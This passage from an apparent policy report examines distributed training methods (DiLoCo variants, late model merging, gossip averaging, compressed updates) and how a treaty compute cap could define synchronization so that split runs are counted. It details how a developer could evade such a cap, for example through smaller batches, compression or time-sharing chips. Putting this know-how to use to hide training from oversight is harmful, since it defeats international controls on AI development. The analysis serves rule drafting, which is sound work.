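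Google's tests are the most informative because they compare Decoupled DiLoCo with data-parallel training on the same model and data. In one test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo, against 70.1 and 58.7 with data-parallel training. The number of replicas made little difference up to eight. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, the text average held steady but the image average fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Google's researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce that loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that the company also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

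No data-parallel version of INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B exists, so they can only be compared with other developers' models. Lidin and colleagues compared both with Meta's Llama 2 models and with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, K2 65.5 and Llama 2 70B 65.6. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored lowest, with 80.6 per cent against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

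INTELLECT-1 did worse. It scored 32.7 on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 with fewer parameters but about 40 per cent more compute. Lidin and colleagues attribute some loss of quality to INTELLECT-1's longer synchronization interval. Epoch AI rates the model more favourably, and estimates that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

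Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of H. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model whose contributors exchanged compressed updates over the internet at every step. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, more than Covenant-72B had seen, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. If the interval were the main influence on quality, Consilience should have scored higher than Covenant-72B, so data and training recipe evidently matter much more.

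Covenant-72B gives some evidence against a large replica penalty. By Epoch AI's rule, using 17 replicas should divide effective compute by about 1.7. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it should have performed like a centralized model trained with 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Instead, it performed close to K2, which used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Better data could explain this, but so could a penalty that keeps shrinking as models grow.

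None of these runs reached the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would prohibit training, though Covenant-72B got about halfway.

### Does the damage show up later?

Developers normally fine-tune a model after its main training so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. A model could match another on perplexity and still be harder to fine-tune. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. Acker and colleagues trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers, using H = 100 in the main stage and H = 30 afterwards. After the main stage, DiLoCo scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for data-parallel training. After fine-tuning, the data-parallel model scored 33 per cent on MMLU and the DiLoCo model scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Switching to data-parallel training for the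 later stages did not fix the problem. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas had come to represent language in incompatible ways, and that averaging them did lasting damage.

This would be strong evidence that rare synchronization is a real handicap if it held generally, but the gap they reported in their main stage was already unusually large, at 0.15 to 0.20 in the loss, or 16 to 22 per cent in perplexity. Charles and colleagues found a gap of 0.045 for a model of the same size with the same number of replicas, at H = 30. The setups differ in data, optimizer and interval, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap roughly four times as large suggests a problem with this implementation.

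Decoupled DiLoCo tried the same thing with 5-billion-parameter models and found no such collapse. After identical fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a set of school mathematics problems and the data-parallel model 23.8. On a harder version of MMLU, the DiLoCo model scored lower, at 18.6 against 21.4. The paper concludes that fine-tuning doesn't close a gap left by the main training stage, which fits both results. An evader would need to get DiLoCo working well from the start, but Google's results show that this is possible, at least at H = 24.

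### Intervals that change during training

There is little reason to keep H fixed, because replicas move more slowly as the learning rate shrinks during training and can go longer without synchronizing. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the interval automatically. After each round, the method measures how far the replicas have moved and how well their changes agree. It tries a longer interval if they are drifting no more than expected, and shortens the next one if they start to disagree. It also changes the outer momentum and learning rate to suit the length of the round.

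They trained a 215-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with eight workers, and compared their method with two older schedules that lengthen the interval according to a formula:

| Method | Synchronizations | Average interval | Evaluation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-parallel training | 50,000 | 1 step | 2.723 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 685 steps | 2.784 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 500 steps | 2.802 |
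| Linear schedule, plain averaging | 100 | 500 steps | 2.869 |
| Quadratic schedule, plain averaging | 41 | 1,220 steps | 2.879 |

AutoLoCo beat DiLoCo with 27 per cent fewer synchronizations, although both stayed well behind data-parallel training. The better timing did not account for the improvement. In a smaller test with four workers, adjusting the interval alone gave a slightly higher loss than DiLoCo. The loss fell below DiLoCo's only when He and colleagues also corrected the outer optimizer.

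The two older schedules support the same conclusion. Both use plain averaging instead of DiLoCo's outer momentum. Going from 100 synchronizations to 41 raised the loss by 0.010, or about 1 per cent in perplexity. Going from DiLoCo to the linear schedule, with the same number of synchronizations, raised it by 0.067. The schedules differ in other ways too, but using plain averaging, a choice unrelated to frequency, seems to have raised the loss several times more than cutting synchronizations by more than half.

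DiLoCo's gap to data-parallel training here is 0.079 at H = 500. That is also not much larger than the gaps Charles and colleagues measured at H = 30 with eight replicas, which were 0.069 for a model of 180 million parameters and 0.057 for one of 335 million. Comparisons across studies are rough, but most of the quality loss seems to appear once copies train separately for a few dozen steps, and making that interval more than ten times longer adds fairly little.

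AutoLoCo came closer to data-parallel quality when He and colleagues used it to fine-tune an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations. With eight workers and 49 synchronizations in about 6,500 steps, it reached a test loss of 0.877, against 0.875 for data-parallel training. DiLoCo synchronized 65 times and reached 0.911.

### Is there a bend in the curve?

The measured loss grows gradually as the interval between synchronizations lengthens. Rahman's formula is logarithmic, so at α = 0.05 doubling the interval lowers efficiency by about 1.5 percentage points, whether it goes from 10 steps to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The logarithm is only a convenient fit, but the sweeps show no sudden drop that it could have smoothed over. The closest thing to a natural boundary is 500 steps, below which Douillard and colleagues saw diminishing returns from synchronizing more often. They found this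 with a single model of 150 million parameters, and larger models tolerate longer intervals, so a treaty that adopted the figure would fix in law an engineering compromise made for one small model.

The cutoffs that a treaty might plausibly use, such as a day or a week, are also at or beyond the edge of the evidence. Covenant-72B took about 40 seconds per step. At that pace, the longest fixed interval in these experiments, 2,000 steps, would last 22 hours, and a week would be about 15,000 steps. Taken at face value, η_H for a 250-billion-parameter model would fall only from 0.93 at Covenant's interval to 0.79 at a week. The replica penalty would probably cause a further reduction, but none of these studies measured how large it would be. Within the range they did measure, a cutoff would mostly separate developers whose models are nearly equal in quality.

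## Can models trained apart for weeks or months be merged only once?

A single late merge works when the copies have already shared much of their training, and developers of open models now routinely finish models this way. It fails almost completely when the copies share only their random starting parameters. In intermediate cases, the merged model is usually better than any of the models merged, but it can still be much worse than a single model trained with their combined compute. The comparison with a single large run is the one that matters for a compute cap, but few researchers have tested it.

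### Loss barriers

Averaging two models gives the point halfway along the straight line between their parameters, and nothing guarantees that this point is a good model. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured what lies along the line. For two models with parameters W₁ and W₂, let E(α) be the error of the model with parameters αW₁ + (1−α)W₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. Then

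barrier = (largest value of E(α)) − ½ × (E(0) + E(1))

If the barrier is about zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 values of α and treated any barrier below 2 percentage points as zero. For language models, researchers usually use the loss instead of the error rate. The function (w²−1)² from Zhang and colleagues' experiment has a barrier of 1 between its two solutions, because it equals 0 at both solutions and 1 at their midpoint.

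In neural networks, barriers arise partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. In model A, both weights of the first neuron are 1 and both weights of the second are −1, so the output is always x. Model B has the two neurons swapped, and its output is also always x. But averaging the weights of A and B makes all four weights zero, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input.

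The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in more than 10^2,500 ways, and nothing makes two runs that start from different random parameters arrive at the same ordering. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging independently pretrained language models gave benchmark scores close to random.

### How much training must the copies share?

Copies of one model start with their neurons in the same order, but that is not enough to ensure they can be merged. Frankle and colleagues trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies of each, trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between them. With no shared training (k = 0), the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Sharing the early part of training removed the barrier. Copies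 of VGG-16 had to share the first 1.5 per cent of training, and copies of ResNet-20 the first 3 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, Inception-v3 needed 16 per cent and ResNet-50 20 per cent.

In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They trained a seed model on text from eight domains, such as court opinions and web pages, then made eight copies and trained each separately on one domain. They held total compute fixed and varied the share that went into the seed model. With no seed phase, averaging the copies' parameters produced a model with a perplexity in the thousands, even though all eight had started from the same random parameters. Averaging worked best when the seed phase took about 60 to 70 per cent of the compute. Larger models may need a smaller share. On text from new domains, the averaged model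 did best with a seed phase of about 60 per cent at 125 million parameters and about 40 per cent at 350 million.

Repeated merging largely removes the need for a shared pretraining phase. When Douillard and colleagues started DiLoCo from random parameters instead of a pretrained model, perplexity got worse by only about 0.1. Presumably the replicas don't settle into different solutions because they return to common parameters every 500 steps.

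The need for a shared phase limits what an evader can gain from one late merge, provided that the rule carries spent FLOP forward to every copy. Suppose the developer spends a fraction s of the project's total compute on the shared phase and divides the rest equally among k copies. Each copy then finishes with

s + (1−s)/k

of the total on its record. With eight copies and s = 0.6, this is 0.65, so the project as a whole can reach only about 1.5 times the cap before every copy exceeds it. With s = 0.2, as for ResNet-50, it is 0.30, and the project can reach 3.3 times the cap. The value of s for a very large language model is unknown. An evader might also accept a worse model in exchange for a smaller s.

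### Does the time apart matter?

Copies that split late also have less time to drift, so Frankle and colleagues checked whether this explained their result. After making the copies at step k, they restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained each copy for the full length of a normal run. Even with the extra training, the barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment, so the point at which the copies split determined whether they stayed connected.

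Longer separation did matter when the copies learned different tasks from small datasets. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on five tasks, including mathematics, code and safety. They saved each copy at several points, up to five times the training length that gave the lowest loss on its own task. The barrier between copies grew steadily but stayed below 0.35. Even so, after the longest training, plain averaging lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy.

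This result depended on the merging method. TIES, which discards each copy's smallest changes and resolves conflicts between the directions of the rest, did best with copies that had trained well past the point where each performed best on its own. Kozodoi and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, small additions to the model that limit how much training can change it, so ordinary training might push copies further apart.

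Together, these results suggest that time apart is a poor predictor of whether a merge will succeed. Copies trained on shuffled shares of the same data may merge well after a long separation, while copies that each learn a different task may merge badly after a much shorter one.

### Models that never shared any training

If the order of the neurons is the obstacle, a developer can try reordering one model's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) did this in *Git Re-Basin* with two ResNets trained independently on a dataset of small images, and reduced the barrier to zero. They also gave a counterexample in which reordering isn't enough.

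Language models have more of these symmetries. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, computes the same function if a developer reorders its attention heads or rotates the vectors that pass between its layers, as long as the neighbouring weights change to compensate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports a loss barrier of 1.68 between two transformers of about 10 million parameters, trained from different random starts. Reordering reduced the barrier to 0.66, and also allowing sign changes reduced it to 0.42, which still multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

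In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) went further by transforming both models, using gradient descent to find transformations that lower the loss between them. They obtained a barrier near zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions.

However, a zero barrier is of limited use to an evader, because it means only that the models along the line are no worse than the average of the two parents. If each parent used half of the compute, the merged model may be only about as good as a single model trained with that half. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of existing ones, has worked better than merging for models trained from scratch. But distillation takes more compute than merging, and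 it is itself a training run that a rule could count. Still, alignment methods have improved quickly, so it would be unwise for a rule to assume that models with different random starts can never be usefully merged.

### Late merging in open models

Souping began as an alternative to keeping only the best of several versions of a model fine-tuned with different settings, as Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) describe in *lo-fi*.

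The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did something similar near the end of training for its open OLMo 2 models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. In mid-training, a shorter stage on higher-quality text, it trained three copies separately on the same 50 billion tokens, each in a different order, and averaged them once. For the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, it averaged four copies, three trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion.

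By the formula C = 6ND, the largest of these models took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, more than the MIRI draft treaty would allow. Only about 8 per cent of that went into the separate copies, which were probably not apart for long. One of Ai2's clusters has 1,024 H100s, and at 40 per cent of peak speed a cluster of that size would train the copy with 300 billion tokens in about 39 hours. So a single late merge is ordinary practice, but the copies here were apart for only days, after a very long shared phase.

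Ai2 also tested the method on six data mixes, comparing the average of three copies with the best single copy. On the general benchmarks, the average scored at least as high for all six mixes. On a set of 200 school mathematics problems, it did so for five, but for the sixth it scored 43.0 against the single copy's 60.5, a difference probably too large to be chance. These tests are good evidence that a merged model usually beats the copies it was made from, but they can't show whether it matches one large run, because each average used three times the compute of the single copy it was compared with.

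### Does a merge match one run of the same total size?

A simple model shows how a merge can beat every parent and still fall short of one large run. Suppose that k copies finish in the same valley, where the loss is above its minimum by ½h(θ−θ*)². Here θ* is the best value of the parameter and h is the steepness of the valley. Copy i finishes at θ* + b + eᵢ. The offset b is common to all the copies and reflects training that they still lack. The error eᵢ is random and independent for each copy, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected excess loss is

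one copy: ½h(b² + σ²)

average of k copies: ½h(b² + σ²/k)

Averaging removes most of the random error but leaves b unchanged. A single run with the compute of all k copies could train for k times as many steps, which would reduce b. A merge should therefore do about as well as the single run only when further training would hardly have reduced b. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this result in *Trajectory Soup*.

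Fine-tuning often meets that condition, since the model is already close to where it will end up. Wortsman and colleagues tested this with lo-fi, a method in which several machines each fine-tune their own copy without communicating, and the developer averages the copies once at the end. They compared it with synchronizing at every step on the same amount of data. With four copies of DeiT-base, an image classifier, a single copy scored 85.66 per cent accuracy, the merged model 86.00 and the synchronized model 85.96. With the larger DeiT-large, the merged model scored 87.10 and the synchronized model 87.12. Dividing the same data among 16 copies of DeiT-base lowered the merged model's accuracy slightly, to 85.73. Lo-fi also roughly matched the synchronized baseline on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It did less well on CLIP, another image model, where it needed more passes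 through the data to overtake the baseline.

Huang and colleagues ran what appears to be the largest equal-compute test, at the mid-training stage. Their model has 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. They trained three branches from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate, and compared the merged branches with one longer run on the same total number of tokens. The single run, averaged over its best checkpoints, scored 68.55 across a set of benchmarks. Averaging the three branches' final checkpoints gave 68.43, and averaging each branch's best checkpoints before averaging the branches gave 68.72. After identical fine-tuning, the three models ranked the same way, scoring 61.11, 61.05 and 61.39 respectively.

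Differences this small amount to a tie. Huang and colleagues chose this stage because a single run had stopped improving, and the simple model predicts a tie at that point. The accounting also slightly favours the merge because it leaves out the compute they used to choose which checkpoints to combine.

Earlier in training, a plain merge does much worse. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues spent half of the compute on the seed model and half on the eight separate copies, which trained alone for about a day. At 1.3 billion parameters, the equal-weight average had a perplexity of 18.0 on the eight training domains, against 14.2 for a single run with the same compute. A single model with 350 million parameters reached 16.3 using about a quarter of the GPU time, so by that measure merging wasted more than three quarters of the compute. On eight new domains the gap was smaller, 19.5 against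 18.4, and merging wasted roughly half of the compute.

Li and colleagues got a better result by weighting the average to suit each domain, which lowered perplexity on the training domains to 13.4, below that of the single run. But each kind of text then needs its own average, so the developer has to keep all eight copies and work out which mixture to use. The developer can also leave the copies unmerged and combine their predictions. A set of 64 copies used this way performed about as well as a single run with 2.5 times the compute, although Li and colleagues had started the later copies from averages of earlier ones. Both methods relied on giving each copy its own kind of text. When Li and colleagues divided the data at random, even combining the predictions of eight copies gave a perplexity of 17.4, much worse than the single run's.

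Dividing data by content can make the merged model worse. *MeMo* (2026) describes fine-tuning two 14-billion-parameter models on separate parts of a dataset of questions about stories, then merging them to serve as a memory for another model. With the best of 14 merging methods, 15.81 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 26.85 per cent when one model was trained on both parts. The joint run took about 48 GPU-hours, the same as the two separate runs together. Neither copy had seen the other's stories, and averaging diluted what each had learned. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) cites several studies in which merging was a good substitute for training on combined data, but only while the changes to the parameters stayed fairly small.

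| Experiment | Training before the split | One run | One merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wortsman and colleagues, DeiT-base (accuracy) | all pretraining | 85.96 | 86.00 |
| Huang and colleagues, best checkpoints (benchmark average) | all pretraining | 68.55 | 68.72 |
| *MeMo* (correct answers, per cent) | all pretraining | 26.85 | 15.81 |
| Li and colleagues, equal weights (perplexity, lower is better) | half of total compute | 14.2 | 18.0 |
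| Li and colleagues, weights for each domain (perplexity, lower is better) | half of total compute | 14.2 | 13.4 |

Separate runs can also be combined without plain averaging. *Mixture of Training* (2026) presents a method that recombines separately trained smaller models into one larger model. The method took 2.85 × 10^20 FLOP to match the quality of a single run that used 2.68 × 10^20, or about 6 per cent more. About a tenth of the method's compute went into a component that a developer has to train only once, so the extra compute would disappear if several projects shared that component. The experiment is small, but it suggests that joining models late may not always cause the large losses seen with plain averaging.

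No published experiment compares a single late merge with an equal-compute run at frontier scale. *Extra-Merge* (2026) calls large-scale merging during pretraining a "nascent frontier". In Huang and colleagues' test, a full branch of 600 billion tokens took about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting the shared pretraining. That is less than half the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and about one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

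It is also unclear whether larger models would do better. The penalty for adding replicas to DiLoCo shrinks as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. But in Branch-Train-Merge, equal-weight averages had perplexity on the training domains 22 per cent higher than that of a single run at 350 million parameters, and 27 per cent higher at 1.3 billion. If that pattern held for much larger models, an evader who split a run halfway through and merged it once would gain little from the extra compute. Splitting only the last tenth of the run would do very little harm to the model, but it would also hide little of the compute.

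## What counts as a synchronization, and how should its frequency be measured?

A cutoff of an hour or a week assumes that replicas synchronize at identifiable moments and that the time between them can be measured. This is easy in the original DiLoCo, because all the workers restart from identical parameters every 500 steps. Newer methods have no such moment, mostly because their designers wanted to save bandwidth and keep training going when machines fail. A rule that covers them has to define a synchronization and then choose a unit for the gap between synchronizations. Depending on the definition, some methods can count as synchronizing anywhere from at every step to never.

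### Exchanging the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each, which the workers exchange in turn. Each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges. In the paper's example, with two fragments and an H of 100, the workers average the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. At step 200 the first fragment is the same on every worker, but the second has been trained separately on each worker for 50 steps. Once training is under way, there is no step at which all the workers hold the same model.

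The workers also keep training while an exchange is in progress. By the time the averaged fragment arrives, each worker's own version has moved on, so the worker mixes the two:

new fragment = α × (worker's own version) + (1 − α) × (shared version)

With α = 0, the worker replaces its copy of that fragment with the shared version, which discards any local updates made to it during the exchange. With α = 0.5, which Douillard and colleagues also tested, the exchange only halves the difference between the workers. Two workers can even apply the same update a few steps apart with little harm to the model.

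If a treaty defined a synchronization as a moment when all replicas hold identical parameters, Streaming DiLoCo would never synchronize, although its models are about as good as those from data-parallel training. If any exchange of parameters counted, the interval in the example would be 50 steps. If the rule measured the number of steps between exchanges of the same parameter, the interval would be 100. The last definition most closely reflects how far the replicas can drift, but a developer could evade it by leaving one small layer out of every exchange, which would make the longest interval the entire training run.

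The pieces can also become so small that there are no gaps between synchronizations to measure. Douillard and colleagues mention the extreme case of a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters. *Agora* (2026) describes a similar method, in which workers average a rotating fraction of their parameters in the background as they train.

### Updates from whichever replicas are ready

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also exchanges fragments, but it doesn't require every replica to take part. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared model. At each step, every replica reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. The syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have reported. It then collects their copies of one fragment, averages them, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. Replicas that have processed more data get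 more weight, and the syncer leaves out any that have failed or fallen behind.

In most of the experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the quorum was a single replica, with a short grace period for others to join. A clause about exchanges among "all replicas" would therefore often miss this method. A clause about exchanges "between replicas" would often miss it too, because the replicas normally communicate only with the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. With 24 fragments, each synchronized every 24 steps, some fragment is in transit at every step. The interval is therefore one step if the definition counts the transfer of any fragment, and 24 steps if it counts only transfers of the same fragment.

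Covenant-72B used a different intermediary, cloud storage. Each peer (a contributor running one replica) uploaded its changes there, and the other peers downloaded them (Lidin et al.). On average, about 24 peers submitted changes in each round, and a validator program selected about 17 of them. The rest could download the updated model without having contributed to it. A definition of synchronization needs to cover indirect exchanges like these and specify whether a peer that only receives has synchronized.

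These designs are practical for large companies. Douillard reports that Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide.

### Averaging in pairs

In gossip methods, each replica averages with one or a few others, then with different ones in the next round, so information spreads through the group without a central program or a group-wide average. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) paired replicas at random every 50 steps. The replicas never became identical, but they drew closer together as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

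With 16 replicas, there are at least four defensible answers to how often such a run synchronizes:

| What the rule counts | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| Any exchange by a replica | 50 steps |
| Time for one replica's learning to reach all the others | at least 200 steps |
| Direct exchange between two particular replicas | 750 steps on average |
| All replicas holding identical parameters | never |

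The second figure follows because the number of replicas that have contributed to any one model can at most double in each round, so reaching 16 takes at least four rounds. The third follows because each replica has 15 possible partners. A rule applied to pairs of replicas would become weaker as the developer added more replicas, because any given pair would synchronize less often. It would be safer to treat replicas as one group if exchanges connect them, either directly or through other replicas.

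Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, treat synchronization as a matter of degree. They measure a round of averaging by its contraction factor ρ, the fraction of the squared disagreement between workers that remains afterwards. Averaging over the whole group gives ρ = 0, and no averaging gives ρ = 1. For M workers in random pairs, the expected value is

ρ = (M − 2) / (2(M − 1))

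which is 0.47 for 16 workers and approaches one half for large groups. A drafter could use this measure to define a synchronization as, say, any exchange that removes at least 90 per cent of the disagreement. But four rounds of pairing in quick succession would leave only about 5 per cent (0.47^4), and none of the four would count by itself.

One of their variants does average over the whole group in every round, but in the background. Each worker starts the next round from its own parameters. When the group average arrives, the worker adds to it the change it has made in the meantime. Every worker's updates reach every other worker, yet after the first round no two workers start from the same model. A clause that required replicas to resume training from common parameters would not cover this variant.

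*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) is the most awkward case for a definition that counts only full averages as synchronizations. Its replicas exchange parameters after every training step, with different partners each time, but each message contains only a small part of the model, about 3 per cent in most of the experiments. The replicas remain different until a final average turns them into one model. Under this definition the run would have one synchronization, the same number as two teams that trained separately for months and then merged their models.

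### Compressed updates

A drafter might try to exclude trivial contact by requiring an exchange to be large. Compression makes this risky. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). After 30 steps, each peer computes its change as in DiLoCo and divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It sends only the 64 largest numbers in each block, rounded to 2 bits each, with another 12 bits to give each number's position. An uncompressed block would take 32 bits per number, so the compression ratio is

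(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) = 146

For a model with 72 billion parameters, this reduces each peer's update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The peer keeps the unsent part of the change, shrinks it by 5 per cent and adds it to the next round's change. A small but persistent change therefore builds up until it is large enough to send.

Covenant-72B's peers all apply the same compressed changes, so they return to identical parameters after every round. A clause about common parameters would therefore cover the run. A clause about replicas that "exchange their parameters" might not, because the peers send only a small selection of changes. A clause that set a minimum size for each exchange based on the full model certainly would not cover it.

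Compression also makes bytes a poor unit for measuring frequency. Douillard and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, once with data-parallel training and once with Streaming DiLoCo, which sent each change as a 4-bit number. The first run exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the second exchanged 11, but both had an evaluation loss of 2.45. A cutoff in bytes would separate these runs even though they produced nearly the same model, and drafters would have to lower it whenever compression improved.

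### Learning without shared parameters

Models can also learn from each other's outputs. *TallyTrain* (2026) distinguishes methods that exchange parameters, gradients or parameter changes from methods that exchange predictions. Exchanging predictions works even when the models have different designs and their parameters therefore can't be averaged.

In codistillation, several models train at the same time, each learning partly from the training data and partly by imitating the others' predictions. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) proposed this as a way to spread training over more machines. It reported that out-of-date predictions did little or no harm, so the models need to communicate only occasionally. In *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020), two copies of an image classifier trained this way reached about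 the same accuracy as data-parallel training, 76.1 per cent, with a thousandth of the communication per step.

The two papers describe different ways to do this. The models can send each other their predictions, or they can send copies of their parameters so that each machine can compute the others' predictions itself. The models learn the same thing either way, but a legal clause about exchanging parameters would cover only the second method, and one about averaging parameters would cover neither.

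The evidence for language models is more limited. *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) presents a method for fine-tuning them jointly by sharing logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. But none of these results shows that exchanging predictions could replace averaging in a large pretraining run.

Ordinary text can also transfer what one model has learned to another, sometimes in ways a reader wouldn't notice. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such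 hidden transfer to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), so it may not occur in full training. Transferring a preference for an animal is also very different from transferring a dangerous capability.

A definition broad enough to cover most of these methods could count any transfer of parameters, gradients or changes to them that affects a model still in training, whatever the transfer's size and whether or not it goes through an intermediary. Replicas would form one group if such transfers linked them in both directions, even through other replicas. This would cover Streaming DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo, gossip and Covenant-72B. It would not cover a laboratory that downloads a public model once, but a rule could handle that case by adding the FLOP already spent on that model to the new run's total.

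Adding outputs to the definition is harder. Much text on the web now comes from language models, so a clause covering training on another model's outputs could link almost every developer to almost every other. A narrower clause could cover only predictions that models exchange while both are still training, which would include codistillation. But a developer could avoid that clause by finishing one model before training the next on its outputs.

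### Steps and hours

Researchers give H in steps, but the time a step takes varies. Charles and colleagues estimated step times for three models in a simulation of training across data centres. DeepSeek-V3 takes less time per step than the smaller Llama model because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| Model | One step | 30 steps | 500 steps | Steps in a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
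| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 seconds | 24 seconds | 7 minutes | 756,000 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 26 seconds | 13 minutes | 3.6 hours | 23,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 2.8 hours | 30,000 |

With a cutoff of one hour, synchronizing every 500 steps would count as one run for the smallest model and several runs for either of the others. The time between synchronizations also depends on hardware, not just model size. INTELLECT-1 also had 10 billion parameters, but took about 23 seconds per step because each contributor had only a few chips.

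A developer can easily manipulate the number of steps between merges, because smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of data. Each replica of Covenant-72B processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 393,000 tokens, and took 30 steps between merges. With 48 sequences per step, the same data would have taken 120 steps. The developer would have appeared to synchronize a quarter as often, even though each merge came at the same point in the data. Small batches use large clusters less efficiently, but Charles and colleagues found that they generally don't harm a data-parallel model. A developer could also add steps with a learning rate close to zero, which would barely change the model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, replicas run at different speeds, so there isn't a single step count for all of them.

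Hours are easier to understand and don't depend on the batch size. But they depend on the hardware, since a replica with twice as many chips can do about twice as much training in an hour. A cutoff in hours would allow more training between merges as chips improved. A developer can also lengthen the interval between merges without leaving chips idle. Someone with seven models could train each for one day a week on the same chips, so that each model's replicas merged once a week after only one day of training. Each model would take seven times as long, but all seven would be finished in the time it would take to train them one after another.

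### Compute between synchronizations

Counting tokens avoids both problems, because neither the batch size nor the speed of the chips changes how much text a replica has processed, but it doesn't account for the size of the model. The 11.8 million tokens that each Covenant-72B replica processed between merges would have required about a seventh as much computation in a 10-billion-parameter model. The formula C = 6ND includes model size and gives 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.18 × 10^7), or 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP per replica between merges.

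The same interval looks like this in each unit:

| Unit | Covenant-72B, per replica | How to make exchanges look rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 30 | use smaller batches |
| Time | 20 minutes | train several models in turn |
| Tokens | 11.8 million | divide the text into shorter tokens |
| Bytes sent | about 2 gigabytes | compress more |
| FLOP | 5.1 × 10^18 | perform useless computation |

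FLOP are the hardest of these to inflate, because useless computation costs as much as useful computation and also counts towards the threshold that the developer is trying to stay below. The rule should count FLOP per replica rather than for the whole group. Otherwise a developer could lengthen the measured interval just by adding replicas.

A cutoff in FLOP could be an absolute number. Suppose replicas count as separate runs if each performs at least 10^20 FLOP between synchronizations. Covenant-72B would be one run, and its peers would have to merge about 20 times less often, about every 590 steps, to count as separate runs. But the same cutoff would be far too low for a larger run. If ten replicas split the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, they could merge 38,000 times and still count as ten runs.

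The cutoff could instead be a share of each replica's total compute. At 1 per cent, replicas that merged at even intervals would count as one run if they merged at least 100 times, whatever the size of the model. DiLoCo's main experiment, with 128 rounds, would be one run, and so would Covenant-72B, which merged an estimated 5,500 times.

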